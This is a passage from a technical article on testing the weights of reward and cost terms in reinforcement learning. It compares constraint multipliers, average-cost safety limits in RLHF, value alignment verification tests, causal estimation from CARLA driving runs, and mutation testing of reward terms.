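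A final λ of zero therefore resembles a surviving deletion mutant. Near misses could still matter under a different limit, since lowering it from 12 to 8 slows the robot down. A λ of zero also means little before training has settled. With a limit of 8 and a step of 5, λ in this example keeps alternating between 0 and 10 and never reaches 4. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the multiplier lags behind changes in the policy, so the penalty is first too weak and then too strong. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) also lists the standard method among those that can jump between extremes, and proposes an alternative that avoids this.

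More seriously, the limit usually applies to the average cost across responses. *Safe RLHF* uses an average because guaranteeing the safety of every possible response is difficult. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two responses, where any cost above zero is unsafe. One response has a cost of −10 and the other has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

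This also happened when Peng and colleagues trained language models. They started with a model that met the average limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and further training with that limit didn't make it safer. They then counted every safe response as zero, so that very safe responses couldn't compensate for unsafe ones. In the example with two responses, this change raises the average to 2.5, which exceeds the limit, so λ increases. After they trained the language model this way, it gave fewer unsafe responses.

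Rare situations can disappear from an average even without such compensation. Suppose a car may have at most one collision per 1,000 drives. A child runs into the road in one drive out of 10,000, and the car hits the child every time. If the car has no other collisions, its rate is a tenth of the limit, so λ falls to zero. The limit then has no effect on training, although it was meant to prevent such accidents.

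Zhang and colleagues address this with a neural network that assigns a separate multiplier to every situation. They point out that a single multiplier tends to make a policy too cautious in safe places and still unsafe in dangerous ones. A map of the separate multipliers would come closer to showing which scenarios cover a safety term. But the network can also penalize safe situations near a hazard, or lose the penalty for a hazard that the policy has stopped visiting. Their training method reduces these errors, though their proof that it finds the right multipliers assumes a simpler problem than most real ones and a network that can represent the multipliers exactly.

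A trained model may exceed even an average limit on new data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that *Safe RLHF* gives no formal guarantee that the model meets its limit, and develops a method that aims to guarantee this with high probability.

### Testing whether the weights are right

A scenario can cover a weight that has the wrong value, as the lorry example showed. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, designed a test for the values themselves and compared it to a driving test. They assume that a person knows which decisions are right, that the agent chooses optimally for its own weights, and that the person and the agent describe situations with the same terms.

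Each right decision then rules out some weights. Let s be the weight on risk and t the weight on delay, and suppose a good driver would make these choices:

| Preferred | Rejected | Preferred option is cheaper when |
|---|---|---|
| Wait: risk 0.1, delay 5 | Squeeze past: risk 0.5, delay 1 | s > 10t |
| Pass with a wide gap: risk 0.2, delay 1 | Wait: risk 0.1, delay 6 | s < 50t |
| Wait: risk 0.1, delay 5 | Cut in: risk 1.1, delay 1 | s > 4t |

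On a graph with t on the horizontal axis and s on the vertical, each choice limits the weights to one side of a straight line through the origin. The first two choices leave a wedge between the lines s = 10t and s = 50t. The third rules out nothing more, because any weights with s above 10t also have s above 4t, so a test needs only the first two questions. With more weights, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and a standard optimisation method finds the redundant questions.

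One car has s = 20 and t = 1, and another has s = 8 and t = 1. In the first situation, the first car waits and the second squeezes past. Deleting the risk term changes the first car's choice, and doubling the risk weight changes the second's. The situation therefore covers the risk weight in both cars, but only the first car passes Brown and colleagues' test.

In a grid world with an island surrounded by water, two questions were enough to verify any agent that met the assumptions. One checked that the agent preferred reaching the goal to crossing more land, and the other that it preferred land to water. Brown and colleagues also ran a driving experiment with a simulated person. The best tests classified every set of weights correctly, and one used six of the 100 questions the simulated person had answered.

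A pilot study with human preferences reached 72% accuracy. This is weak evidence in either direction, because the researchers supplied the preferences themselves and judged whether weights were acceptable by looking at the resulting driving. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that judging weights this way can miss bad behaviour in situations a reasonable driver rarely reaches.

They also drop questions whose two options are nearly tied, so that an agent with slightly different but acceptable weights can still pass. An automated search for weight coverage instead looks for near-ties, such as the barrel in the empty road.

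The assumption that the agent chooses optimally is essential. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish with certainty that an arbitrary agent is aligned, because an agent that acts at random might answer every question correctly by chance. With ten questions and two options each, the probability of this is 1 in 1,024. In their grid-world experiments, tests based on querying the agent's weights or preferences were always correct, while tests based only on its actions sometimes passed agents with the wrong weights.

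### Estimating an effect from old runs

Causal inference is a set of statistical methods for separating cause from coincidence in data that didn't come from a controlled experiment. The tester draws a graph of which variables may affect which others, uses it to decide which variables to adjust for, and estimates the effect of one variable on an outcome. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to four driving agents in the CARLA simulator.

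In one test, Foster and colleagues recovered the penalties in CARLA's scoring formula from recorded drives. A collision with another vehicle, for example, multiplies the score by 0.60. Driving outside the lane also lowers the score and interacts with the share of the route completed. When they left out this interaction, their estimate for one agent fell to 0.482, which made a correct penalty look faulty.

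This resembles measuring a weight, but the formula belongs to the benchmark that grades the agents, not to any agent's objective. The study by Foster and colleagues therefore doesn't show that the method works for a weight in an objective.

In another test, they replaced the car with a smaller one, which made the two trained agents commit more or worse infractions. The estimates were similar when they used only half the data, with each car driving different routes. A tester could study a weight in the same way, but would need data in which the weight takes different values. If every recorded drive used a comfort weight of 2, those drives alone can't show what a weight of 4 would have done, and the tester would have to make a mutant with a weight of 4 and run it.

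Some developers already have data suitable for measuring a term's influence. Said and colleagues ran their planner with 50 random combinations of weights, and policies that take weights as inputs are trained on many combinations. Records from successive software releases are riskier to use, because a release that changes a weight may also change other parts of the program.

When Foster and colleagues measured how much slower a newer version of CARLA ran, they also tried to correct for variables missing from the logs, such as the number of pedestrians. Their results were closer to their reference estimates when they ignored those variables (median error 0.001) than when they applied the correction (0.31). The case therefore gives little evidence that the correction would help with weights.

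An average can also hide an effect that occurs in only a few scenarios, which weight coverage is designed to find. In the 2019 experiment, deleting the speed-limit penalty changed the path in one scenario out of ten. In another simulator, the average of that effect over all ten scenarios could be too small to distinguish from noise.

### When mutation is cheaper

The methods answer different questions, so the cheapest one isn't always a substitute for the others:

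| Method | Question | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Weight mutation | Does changing this weight change behaviour in any scenario in the suite? | Weights that the tester can change, or retraining |
| Reward decomposition | Which terms favour this action over that one? | A separate value estimate for each term |
| Constraint multiplier | Does the limit restrict the best policy on average? | Training that has settled |
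| Value alignment verification | Are the weights within an acceptable range? | Known right decisions and an agent that follows its weights |
| Causal estimation | How much does this variable change the outcome on average? | Varied data and a correct causal graph |

For a planner with weights in a configuration file, mutation usually takes the fewest resources of any way to find out how changing a weight affects the planner's behavior. The tester doesn't need known right answers, a causal graph or new training. Foster and colleagues' drives took about 13 minutes each, and at that rate the 430 simulations of the 2019 study would take one computer about four days.

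Mutation testing takes a lot of computation when each mutant needs its own training run. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) retrained a small tool-using language model for 350 steps at a time, removing a different one of five reward terms in each run. Removing the term for giving tools the right inputs lowered the score on one benchmark by 4.2 points but raised it on another. Reward decomposition would need only one training run, but it is hard to apply to this model because the training method, GRPO, compares whole attempts with one another and doesn't learn the value estimates that decomposition divides up.

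When a tester does retrain, the choice of mutant also matters. *LocusRL* (2026) reversed the sign of one reward term for a language-model agent that plays competitive games. The agent became much worse in all three training runs, yet with the correct sign it did no better than an agent rewarded only at the end of the game. A tester who wants to know whether a term is worth keeping therefore learns more from deleting it than from reversing its sign.
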